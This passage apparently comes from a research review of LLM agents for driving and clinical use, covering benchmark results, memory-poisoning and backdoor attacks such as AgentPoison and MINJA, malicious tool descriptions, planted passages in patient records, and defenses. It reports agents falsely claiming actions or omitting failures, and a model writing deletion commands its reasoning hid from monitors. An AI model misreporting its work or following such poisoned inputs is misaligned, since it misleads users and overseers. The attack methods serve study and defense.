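| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 52% | 38% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% | 37% |

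Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead on ordinary requests, but GPT-5 is better at telling users when it can't do something. A carmaker that tested only ordinary requests would miss GPT-5's advantage. GPT-5 was inconsistent on ambiguous tasks, though. It solved 68 percent of them at least once in three runs, almost twice the share it solved every time.

Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks on which GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 performed inconsistently or always failed. Acting before gathering the necessary information accounted for about 80 percent of GPT-5's persistent failures on ordinary tasks and about 90 percent on ambiguous ones. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 misled the driver in about 40 percent of its failures by claiming to have done something it had no means of doing. GPT-5 more often misled the driver by leaving something out, in about 70 percent of its failures on these tasks. For example, it might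 carry out the main request without mentioning that it could not make a required weather check. Drivers may find such an omission harder to notice than a false claim about a window, which they can check by looking.

Slow replies are another obstacle. GPT-5 took 22.7 seconds per model call, so a request needing four calls would take about a minute and a half. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 1.1 seconds but completed only 48 percent of the ordinary tasks in all three runs. The test leaves out the separate rule-based software that the researchers say would normally check safety-critical actions in a production car.

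Adding checks around the model has helped only a little so far. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports on one such system, built around Claude Opus 4.8, that ran on 30 hidden CAR-bench tasks. It completed 16 tasks (53.3 percent) in all three runs, compared with 15 (50.0 percent) for the organizers' baseline. It completed 24 (80.0 percent) in at least one run, compared with the baseline's 20 (66.7 percent). The checks removed errors from individual drafts, but the model still wrote a different draft each time.

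Some commands are clear and possible, but the assistant still shouldn't carry them out. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tests this separately, with 202 scenarios in which a language model must decide whether to authorize a spoken command.

### When the user means harm

The simulated users in τ-bench and CAR-bench mostly make ordinary requests. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) added users who try to manipulate the agent, and ran more than 8,000 simulated conversations based on 132 scenarios in seven domains, including healthcare, finance and education. In one, a user asks a telemedicine agent for a controlled drug, and the agent prescribes it without verification. In another, a user tries to convince a smart-home agent that there is no fire while smoke is filling the kitchen.

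The agents showed a safety risk in 62 percent of cases, with individual models ranging from 49 to 71 percent in the main comparison. The researchers chose safety-critical situations and challenging users, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A conversation counted as risky if it failed any of five measures, which ranged from system security to legal rights. GPT-4o judged the conversations, with 90 percent accuracy against human experts in a sample of 100.

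The study's comparisons are more useful than its total. Multi-turn conversations revealed up to three times as many risks as single-message tests. Agents facing malicious users were up to 46 percent more likely to behave riskily when they also had tools. Well-meaning users often made the agent safer by volunteering information it needed. Two reasoning models had lower risk rates, 35 percent for DeepSeek's R1 and 47 percent for OpenAI's o1, but the difference between them shows that reasoning ability alone didn't determine safety.

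These models are now old, and newer ones have probably improved on the same scenarios. Later work has made malicious users look like a smaller part of the problem, because most of the failures it found would remain even if an agent could detect every malicious user. GPT-5 concealed a missing weather check from a simulated driver who had no bad intentions, and the models that Omar and colleagues tested made harmful clinical choices almost as often after a neutral request as after an order from a superior.

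### Patients who ask about their own health

A clinician can recognize that a potassium value is implausible, whereas most patients can't. Patients also have to decide which symptoms are worth mentioning.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots affect people's medical decisions in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then tried to name a relevant condition and choose the right response, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

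| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The chatbots could name the conditions, but this often didn't help because people left out details or didn't pick the right suggestion. A newer model may ask better questions, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that it does. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

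How a patient words a question also matters. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied this using real questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. They had a model rewrite each question as a neutral clinical description that kept the medical facts but removed features of the patient's wording. In a hypothetical example, "I'm scared this is my heart, my chest has been tight since lunch" might become "chest tightness for several hours".

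The researchers then compared the diagnoses that several leading models suggested for each version. With the neutral wording, the models suggested fewer diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible. But they also included fewer of the most likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. Even with the original wording, the models often left these out.

So neither wording is better for every purpose. A doctor may prefer the short list because it resembles how physicians answer, but a patient deciding whether to go to an emergency department needs to know the dangerous possibilities. An agent that tidies up a patient's message before passing it to a diagnostic model could remove a warning sign without changing any medical fact. Li and colleagues compared the lists with reference diagnoses that other language models had generated, not with what the patients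 turned out to have. They also tested only single messages, so a conversation in which the agent asks questions could give different results.

A smaller test on medical exam questions used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and less capable model. The model often changed its diagnosis when the user stated a conflicting belief. Adding urgency and anxiety, or writing in the first person, had smaller effects. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered accuracy on one exam by more than a fifth, to 59.9 percent. Patients don't supply a list of options, so multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model would answer patients.

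Google has built an agent for personal health questions. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports on a *Nature* study of the agent. The agent did better than Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, on personal health tasks, but 17 percent of its summaries had safety gaps.

About one summary in six had a gap. This rate does not measure how many people were harmed, and a gap could matter a great deal or hardly at all. If gaps occurred independently, there would be an 84 percent chance of at least one gap in any ten summaries.

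In the Stanford trial, a physician who knew the patient could correct a discharge draft before using it, but the user of a personal health agent may be the only person who sees its summary and may not know that a warning is missing.

### How far simulated users stand in for real ones

Apart from the patient trial and some of the health studies, nearly all of these results come from conversations in which a language model played the user. This is cheap in CAR-bench, where simulating the user for 100 tasks cost about 8 cents, while running GPT-5 as the agent cost about 11 dollars. Simulation also lets researchers repeat the same request and test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

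Simulated users make mistakes, and measures that require repeated success magnify their effect. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected every failure in 1,200 GPT-5 runs, five for each of 240 tasks. The simulated user had made an error in 41 runs, or 3.4 percent. A perfect record on a task requires success in all five runs, and these errors were the only reason GPT-5 missed one on 18 tasks, or 7.5 percent. GPT-5 was therefore somewhat more consistent than its score indicated. However, the researchers inspected only failures, so they would have missed successful runs in which the simulated user made the task easier by revealing too much.

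Simulated users can be believable without being representative of real users. Zhou and colleagues judged the simulated users believable in 92 percent of a sample of 100 conversations. A real person could plausibly have behaved that way, but this doesn't show that real people usually do. Kirmayr and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between simulated users of different ages, conversational styles and technical skill, but one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played all of them. An older driver who pauses mid-sentence may differ from a younger one in ways that a written persona doesn't reproduce.

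Researchers have begun to compare simulated users directly with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this on 165 τ-bench tasks, measuring how the two groups differ in behavior and how each rates the agent. *Lost in Simulation*, which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. In medicine, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict the failures that occurred with human participants.

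Simulated users are useful for finding faults. If an assistant claims to have opened a window that it can't control, that is a fault whether a person or a simulator made the request. Tests with simulated users are much weaker evidence of how often a fault will occur, because that depends on what real people ask, what they leave out and whether they notice a wrong answer. To learn how often its agent moves the wrong appointment, a clinic would need to observe it with real patients and have staff check each change before it takes effect.

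## Poisoned memory tested on a driving, a question-answering and a health-record agent

Xiong and colleagues found that an agent that retrieves past cases tends to repeat them, including their mistakes. In their experiments, the bad cases got into memory by accident. An attacker can also put them there on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues tested memory poisoning on the driving agent Agent-Driver, the health-record agent EHRAgent, and a ReAct agent that answers general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia passages. They describe their attack as the first backdoor attack on agents that retrieve from a memory. A backdoor is a harmful behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

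### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what they can see and change. Here, the attacker can add a few entries to the memory but doesn't retrain the language model or remove genuine entries. Each planted entry contains an ordinary request with the trigger added and a response that serves the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent does harm whenever a later request contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

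The attacker needs write access to the agent's memory, which is easier to get for some agents than for others. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some companies rent their agent's memory from an outside service, but few outsiders can write to a hospital's database. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the encoder that turns requests into lists of numbers, but this matters less because triggers built for one encoder often worked on others.

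The hardest part of the attack is getting the trigger into someone else's request, because a doctor won't type an odd phrase by chance. Gowda (2026) notes in *MEMSAD* that this requires control of the user interface or a separate prompt injection. When earlier researchers repeated the attack without the trigger in the request, the agent retrieved a planted entry only a quarter of the time. Gowda found that it did so every time when the trigger was present.

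| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted entries | Target action | End-to-end effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | Decides to stop suddenly | Trajectory strays too far from the human driver's |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | Cites the trigger in its reasoning | Gives a wrong or unhelpful answer |
| Health records | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | States in its reasoning that it will delete a patient's data | Writes a deletion command in its code |

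EHRAgent normally starts with only four cases in memory. Almost every attack that Chen and colleagues tried worked against a memory that small, so they made the test harder by adding 700 cases from successful runs. But two planted entries in 700 is nearly three times the 0.1 percent limit that the paper gives for the planted share, and even one would have exceeded it.

### Why the search picks planted entries

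We can think of each request as a point on a map, where the encoder puts similar requests close together. Questions about laboratory results form one cluster and questions about prescriptions another. Adding the same unusual phrase to a planted request and a new one moves both points in the same direction, away from the genuine clusters. The planted request is then the new request's nearest neighbor, so the agent retrieves it.

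A large memory gives little protection against this. The search ranks entries only by closeness, without checking who wrote them or whether their responses are correct, so thousands of genuine entries elsewhere on the map don't compete for the few places in the agent's input. In one of the paper's tests, apparently on the driving agent, retrieval still succeeded 62 percent of the time on average with a single planted entry.

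Requests without the trigger stay in their usual clusters and retrieve genuine cases, so a hospital that tested a poisoned agent on ordinary questions would probably not notice the poisoning.

### Four measures of success

Chen and colleagues report four measures:

- Retrieval success is the share of requests with the trigger for which every retrieved case is a planted one.
- The target-action rate is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action.
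- The end-to-end rate is the share of requests with the trigger that lead to the final harmful effect.
- Benign accuracy is the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly.

The researchers require every retrieved case to be planted because some agents choose among the cases they retrieve. Agent-Driver's language model, for example, picks one past scene and could pick a genuine one. EHRAgent, the health-record agent, had only two planted entries, so it could meet this requirement only if it retrieved at most two cases. It normally retrieves four, so either the researchers lowered that number or they also counted retrievals that included a genuine case.

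The next table gives the results for agents that use GPT-3.5 and a contrastive retriever, an encoder trained to place matching texts close together and other texts far apart. The third column is the product of the first two. It gives the share of all requests with the trigger in which the agent retrieved only planted entries and then took the target action.

| Agent | Retrieval success | Target action after retrieval | Product of the two | End-to-end effect | Benign accuracy (without attack) |
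|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% (91.6%) |
| Question answering | 65.5% | 73.6% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 65.7% (66.7%) |
| Health records | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 58.3% | 72.9% (73.0%) |

The attack barely changed benign accuracy, but the tests used only 250 driving scenes, 229 general questions and 100 health-record questions. With 100 questions, each answer counts for one point, so a real drop of several points could easily go unnoticed.

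### What the headline figure counts

In their published abstract, Chen and colleagues claim an average attack success rate of at least 80 percent on each agent. Only retrieval success reaches that level, averaging 81.2 percent over all agents, models and retrievers. End-to-end success averages 62.6 percent. On the question-answering agent, even retrieval success never exceeded 66.7 percent, so the claim doesn't hold for every agent, whichever measure is used.

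The end-to-end rate is the better guide to danger, but it doesn't count injuries either. For the driving agent, the appendix defines success as follows:

(1/T) ∫ ‖p̂(s) − p(s)‖² ds > limit

Here p̂(s) is the planned position at time s, p(s) is the human driver's position, and T is three seconds. This is an open-loop test. A sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision on a highway and do no harm on an empty street, but the test would count both the same. For the record agent, EHRAgent, success means that the deletion command appears in the code. The command would delete data only if the agent's database permissions allowed it. EHRAgent only has to read records to answer questions, so a hospital could give it an account that can't delete anything.

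The end-to-end figures also lack a control. The paper doesn't report how often the agents produced the same effects without an attack, and for two of the agents that rate can't be zero. The question-answering agent got 33.3 percent of its questions wrong even without an attack. If those errors count as attack successes, the attack accounts for only about 25 of the 58.6 percentage points.

Results from weaker attacks in the same experiments suggest that this is a real problem. One, tested on the question-answering agent with a different retriever, had only 2.8 percent retrieval success but a 44.4 percent end-to-end rate. Without an attack, that agent was wrong 40.4 percent of the time. Another, tested on the driving agent, had 18.5 percent retrieval success and a 37.8 percent end-to-end rate. Some of the gap between retrieval success and the end-to-end rate may come from retrievals that mixed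 planted and genuine cases, which don't count as retrieval success but can still mislead the agent.

### When the reasoning and the code disagree

When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA3, an open-weight model from Meta, the record agent's results looked contradictory. With the contrastive retriever, retrieval succeeded every time and the agent produced the target action 21.5 percent of the time, yet the end-to-end rate was 65.6 percent.

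The most likely explanation is that the two measures check different texts. The target action is a statement in the agent's reasoning, while the end-to-end effect is a command in its code. LLaMA3 probably copied the command from the planted example without first writing that it would delete anything. GPT-3.5, by contrast, almost always announced a deletion but wrote the command in only 58.3 percent of runs.

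The numbers don't fit another reading, in which 65.6 percent is a share of only the runs that reached the target action, though one sentence in the paper's results could mean this. In a test of 100 questions, 21.5 percent is 21 or 22 runs, and no whole number of runs out of 21 or 22 comes to 65.6 percent.

On the first reading, at least 44 percent of LLaMA3's runs contained a deletion command that its reasoning never mentioned. A safety monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed all of these commands. NVIDIA's driving model had a similar mismatch between its explanations and its trajectories, even though nobody was attacking it.

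### An attack that needs only ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access to the agent's memory nor a trigger. The attacker is an ordinary user who words questions so that the agent's own answer treats one patient's data as another's. The agent saves the exchange, and when another user later asks about the first patient, it retrieves that exchange as an example and may look up the wrong person.

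The attack requires users to share one memory and the agent to save a record of what it does. Many agents use a shared memory because one user's solved questions help the others. Separate memories would stop one user from directly poisoning another's, but Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over a coworker's account.

The tests covered nine pairs of patients, drugs, products or terms in each setting. In the table, "saved" is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent generated the false reasoning that goes into memory, and "attack success" is the share of later questions that triggered the same false reasoning.

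| Task | Model | Saved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, one patient swapped for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, one drug swapped for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The average attack success rate is 76.8 percent overall. This figure can't be compared with AgentPoison's 62.6 percent, because it counts false reasoning rather than a final effect. It is closer to AgentPoison's target-action measure, but it covers all later questions, not just those with a successful retrieval. In web shopping, the newer model was easier to mislead, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer here.

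The attacker also supplied more than a fifth of the questions in the record agent's memory, compared with fewer than one in 300 entries in AgentPoison's test. For each pair, the agent began with four legitimate cases and then handled 50 more legitimate questions mixed with 15 from the attacker.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of lowering this share. On three of the patient pairs, raising the number of legitimate questions from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. Attack success fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent for drugs and hardly changed for shopping. They suggest this is because the patient questions are short and similar, so legitimate ones compete more closely with planted ones for places in the agent's input.

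### What six legitimate memories changed

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient-swapping attack on a record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They first left the memory empty, then added six legitimate cases, of which two concerned the patient under attack and four were general health questions.

| Legitimate cases in memory | Cases retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B |
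|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved three cases, the two legitimate ones about the same patient probably filled two of the three places. When it retrieved more, it picked up the planted cases again. In the last row, the memory held only about ten cases, six legitimate and four from the attacker, so the agent was reading nearly all of them.

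Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. Their test is far too small to support this. It used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The 7 percent is rounded from 6.67 percent, which could come from 15, 30 or 45 trials but not from 50. If there were 15 trials, only one attack succeeded. The drop from 62 percent is too large to be chance, but its size for other patients and questions is unknown.

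### Larger memories and newer models

A later test suggests that having many legitimate records in memory doesn't protect the agent. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran MINJA against health-record agents that used GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, and had about 5,800 legitimate records in memory. The attack still succeeded on 60.1 percent of questions about patients and 66.3 percent of questions about drugs. The attacker could ask up to 90 questions per patient pair and 30 per drug pair, so planted records made up less than 2 percent of the memory.

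The 5,800 records were all about other patients, because the researchers had removed those about the patients under attack. The two results may differ because correct cases crowd out the planted ones only when they concern the same patient. If so, the most exposed patients are those newly admitted, about whom the agent hasn't yet answered any questions.

The search method is another possible explanation. Sunil and colleagues compared questions character by character, while the larger test used an encoder to compare their meanings. Nobody has yet varied the two factors separately on the same patients.

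*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark from July, also found that the problem persists. It tested ten agents that handled 91 to 97 percent of ordinary tasks correctly. Without a defense, planted memories shifted 55 to 67 percent of the agents' responses toward the attacker's goal. Memories from other agents or from tool results shifted responses more often than memories from users.

Gowda measured how often an agent with tools took the attacker's action after retrieving a planted entry. The rate was 48 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The paper's own calculations use assumed rates of 57 to 76 percent, depending on the attack, so they may overstate the danger to an agent like this one.

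### Screening what enters the memory

The simplest defenses try to recognize an attack from its text. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable wording, but it lowered AgentPoison's end-to-end rate on the driving agent only from 56.8 to 47.2 percent. They also had a model reword each request before the agent used it. Rewording did little for driving or question answering, but on health records it cut the rate from 58.3 to 17.0 percent with no loss of accuracy. The paper's main text describes the attack as resilient to both defenses, and the health-record result appears only in the appendix.

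Li and colleagues found that a neutral rewording of patients' questions changed which diagnoses a model suggested, so rewording carries its own risk in clinical use.

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions. With an instruction written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 on the patient data but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 on the patient data but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions.

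Newer models may be better at screening. In tests by Chen, Gao and colleagues, screening with GPT-5.4-mini reduced MINJA's success rate from 60.1 to 8.4 percent for patients and from 66.3 percent to zero for drugs. The screening mostly missed a newer attack that the same researchers designed, so a good result against a known attack doesn't show that a filter will stop a new one.

Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on a language model's judgment of the agent's answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent gained no new memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were attacks. The judge rated how convincing an entry sounded, which the attacker controls. The researchers suggest using a database that the agent can't change to check any claim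 that two patients' records have merged.

Reviewing memory entries for errors might not catch AgentPoison. Its 20 planted driving entries were real scenes in which stopping was the right decision, with only the trigger added, so an engineer who checked each decision against the scene would have approved them all.

Routine memory maintenance, such as discarding duplicates, stops some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one that works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times.

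### Comparing entries with each other

A-MemGuard is a defense that works after retrieval. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the agent reasons separately from each retrieved case, and the defense removes any case whose reasoning differs from the consensus. It also saves the failures it finds as lessons.

A-MemGuard's consensus check depends on most of the retrieved cases being genuine. AgentPoison counts retrieval as successful only when every retrieved case is poisoned, and the consensus then supports the attack. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) also finds that A-MemGuard works against a few planted entries but fails when an attacker adds many that agree with each other.

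Published results for A-MemGuard vary widely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops more than 95 percent of attacks and slows the agent by about 15 percent. Chen, Gao and colleagues found that it caught 75.6 percent of the cases planted by their newer attack and wrongly flagged 44.9 percent of legitimate ones. The survey's figure is second-hand, so the independent test deserves more weight, although it covers only patient records and one attack.

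Gowda's detector checks an entry before the agent saves it. A planted entry has to resemble future requests closely or the agent won't retrieve it, and the detector treats that resemblance as a warning sign. In its simplest form, it compares a candidate c with recent requests q and rejects it if

max cos(E(c), E(q)) > μ + κσ

Here E is the encoder, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of this score for known legitimate entries, and κ sets how strict the test is. An attacker who moves the entry away from the requests to avoid detection also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it.

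In Gowda's experiments, a combination of defenses caught every planted entry from three kinds of attack and flagged no legitimate ones. But replacing words with synonyms got planted entries past the detector with almost no effect on retrieval. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these swaps because it applies to gradual changes in an entry's embedding, and swapping a word changes the embedding abruptly.

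### Checking where an entry came from

Some newer defenses focus more on a memory entry's source than on its content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) bases what a memory can authorize on its origin, even after the agent summarizes or repeats the memory. If the origin is lost, a stranger's claim in the agent's summary can look like something the agent established itself.

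In tests on eight models, this defense reduced attack success to zero and still allowed every legitimate action the undefended agent could take. A defense that scored content for trustworthiness let through 68 percent of attacks that disguised an entry's origin in this way. The first defense's results are the strongest for any memory defense so far, but they come from its developers' own benchmark, and nobody has published a test of it on a driving or health-record agent.

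Knowing the source of a memory also doesn't help if a legitimate user, such as a nurse with a genuine account, left a false exchange there. *SMSR* (2026) attaches a cryptographic signature to each approved memory, so the system can reject anything an intruder writes straight into the database. Its tests also include an authenticated attack, in which an ordinary user plants a false policy by talking to the agent and the entry receives a valid signature. The paper calls unsigned entries written directly to the database "MINJA-style", but MINJA's attacker has no direct access to the database, and the entries that attacker plants would be signed.

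### What a defense costs on ordinary days

Most hospitals will face few attacks or none, so they will mainly notice what a defense does to legitimate requests. *The Price of Safety* (2026) finds that studies of memory defenses rarely measure this effect properly. It cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 percent. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) proposes reporting how much of its value the memory retains under attack, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

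*MemPoison* reports both attack success and ordinary accuracy. Cleaning suspicious entries out of memory lowered ordinary accuracy modestly, and agents still handled 93 percent of ordinary tasks. But 27 percent of the poisoned tests still moved the response toward the attacker's goal.

Another possible defense is to save and retrieve fewer memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents which save and retrieve memories freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. An agent could also keep no memory of past questions at all, but this lowered EHRAgent's accuracy by about seven points in the test by Shi and colleagues. If a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by more than that, removing the memory would be better.

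## Attacks through tool descriptions, patient records and road scenes

An attacker may be able to tamper with an agent's other inputs as well as its memory, without changing the model itself. A driving agent also reads descriptions of its tools, a clinical agent reads patient notes and retrieved guidelines, and a driving model that works from images processes whatever is visible beside the road.

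### A malicious tool in the library

An agent chooses a tool by reading a list of names and short descriptions. It doesn't see the code behind them, so it can't check whether the descriptions are accurate. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) studied an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool to a driving agent's library and words its description so that the model will pick it. They tested the attack on Agent-Driver and on a version of AgentThink that they had split into reasoning agents and tool-calling agents.

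Long and Li assume that the attacker can change the library's descriptions but can't see or alter the model or its instructions. But the malicious tool has to return false data, so in practice the attacker must also get working code into the car's software. Someone with that much access might simply rewrite the genuine detection tool, which the agent would call anyway. The attack therefore matters most where an outsider can add tools but can't change existing ones, for example when a developer installs a package from a public repository. A carmaker that fixed its list of tools before release and accepted only signed software would be much harder to attack this way.

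Long and Li describe Agent-Driver as a sequence of four agents for perception, memory, reasoning and planning, of which only the perception agent calls tools. If a pedestrian is crossing and a malicious tool reports an empty road, the perception agent passes on the false report, the memory agent adds past experience that fits an empty road, the reasoning agent finds no hazard, and the planning agent maintains speed. The last three agents reason correctly from the information they have, so checking their logic would reveal no error. The misjudged bus in Agent-Driver's own tests misled the planner in much the same way, although that error was accidental.

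Whether the attack worked depended largely on the wording of the tool's description. The perception agent called a tool 18.3 percent of the time when it had an ordinary description, 34.5 percent when the description made a misleading claim, and 98 percent when it used the researchers' preferred wording. The table shows results for the preferred wording.

| Planned trajectories | Agent-Driver, no attack | Agent-Driver, attacked | AgentThink, no attack | AgentThink, attacked |
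|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 m off, or a collision | 15.5% | 86.3% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| More than 6 m off, or a collision | 2.5% | 82.3% | 2.4% | 79.5% |
| Collision | 0.25% | 4.58% | 0.31% | 3.57% |

Long and Li report a success rate of over 86 percent on the two systems, but the rate was that high only on Agent-Driver. They count an attack as successful if a three-second plan is ever more than three meters from the path a human driver took. About one plan in six strays that far without any attack, so the figures for a six-meter threshold are more informative. They also show a clearer difference between this attack and AgentPoison, the memory attack by Chen and colleagues, which reached 80.6 percent at three meters in the same experiments but only 50.6 percent at six.

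Collisions rose about 18-fold on Agent-Driver, but fewer than one plan in 20 hit anything, so roughly 95 percent of the attacks counted as successful at three meters involved no collision. The collision rate may understate the danger, because a car that is ten meters off course after three seconds could easily crash in the fourth. The scenes were recordings, so the test can't show what would have happened next.

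The researchers also varied the route the false result took. When it went straight from perception to planning, the attack caused more deviations of a few meters. When it passed through the memory or reasoning agent first, 30 to 40 percent of plans were still more than 20 meters off. Long and Li suggest the agents in between reinforce the error as they reinterpret it, but they didn't test this explanation.

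The paper tests eight defenses, all of which reword, mark or add text. The best, an instruction that restricts the model's behavior, lowered the attack's success rate on Agent-Driver from 86.3 to 78.7 percent. (The paper's discussion names a different defense as the strongest, at 84.3 percent, but its table shows three with lower rates.) None of these defenses checks where a tool came from or compares its output with another source. A developer could do both by allowing only reviewed tools and comparing the list of detected objects with one from a separate program. Agent-Driver's built-in collision check might provide that second source if it takes its map directly from the perception network. If the map also comes through the poisoned library, it will show the same falsely empty road and the check will find no collision.

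### Text in a patient's record

A hospital can't close its records the way a carmaker can close its tool library, because staff copy old notes forward, other clinics send letters, and software retrieves outside guidelines. An attacker who controls one of these sources can add a sentence, and the agent has little basis for rejecting it because it looks like a genuine note.

Some researchers hope that several agents discussing a case will catch what one would miss. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested this on two research systems. MDAgents gives a simple case to one clinician agent and a complex case to a team, while MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss every case until they agree. The researchers added a passage supporting a wrong answer to each of 591 questions from American medical licensing exams. Of the eight kinds of passage, two told the model what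 to answer and six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study.

The table shows how often an attack changed the system's correct answer to the attacker's answer. PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it, was the best of the existing defenses. The last column shows the researchers' own defense.

| System and model | No defense | PromptArmor | Checking clinical judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
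| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion helped a little with Qwen and made things worse with Llama. A group that votes can do worse than one agent. If five agents each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16 percent of the time. If each agent's chance is 60 percent, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time. Voting reduces errors only when each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, and it works best when their errors are independent. A passage in the shared record undermines both conditions, because every agent reads it before the discussion starts. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five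 cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds of cases with one.

In one case, MDAgents correctly recommended the preventive drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added a single note claiming a consensus among specialists, it recommended reassurance instead. Notes like this still changed the answer in 31 percent of cases with Qwen and 44 percent with Llama under whichever existing defense worked best. Most of those defenses scan for instructions, which these notes don't contain.

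Both models are open-weight and smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the worst result comes from the older one, so 61 percent is a poor estimate for a product on sale in late 2026. Medical training didn't help, though. With MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, the attack succeeded against MDAgents in 53.7 percent of cases in a test of 100 questions. Sakib and colleagues also cite a peer-reviewed test by Lee and colleagues in JAMA Network Open (2025), in which fabricated studies and guidelines led even recent commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments.

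### Checking judgments against findings

When a model had followed a planted passage, the researchers showed it the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84 to 89 percent of these cases. It could usually recognize that the passage was unsupported when asked directly, but had not done so while reading the whole record.

The defense makes this check a separate step. A small model first labels each sentence in the record as a finding (such as a symptom or test result) or a judgment (such as a diagnosis or recommendation). A larger model then looks for judgments that support the system's answer. If there are any, it checks every judgment in the record against the findings alone, and the software deletes those that fail. The system then decides again. In the newborn's case, the statement that a detectable viral load means high risk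 passes the check, and the planted note fails.

The defense depends on separating the sentences. When the researchers skipped that step, the planted note was counted as evidence for itself, and the specialist-consensus attack succeeded in 33 to 40 percent of cases instead of 10 percent. The full defense costs about two dollars per 1,000 records and hardly changes accuracy on cases without an attack.

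The defense works less well against a persistent attacker. An attacker who rewrote the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases. Free-text recommendations were also harder to protect than multiple-choice answers. On the MPIB benchmark, the defense reduced the rate of harmful recommendations from MDAgents with Qwen only from 26.5 to 14.1 percent.

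The defense also removes good advice. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen scored 37 percent on its own and 83 percent when the researchers added a true note pointing to the right answer. Turning on the defense lowered the score with the note to 52 percent. The checking model keeps only the judgments it can confirm, so it tends to remove a specialist's opinion when the agent most needs it. Exam questions contain few such opinions, but a real record may contain hundreds, so a hospital could lose more useful advice than these tests suggest.

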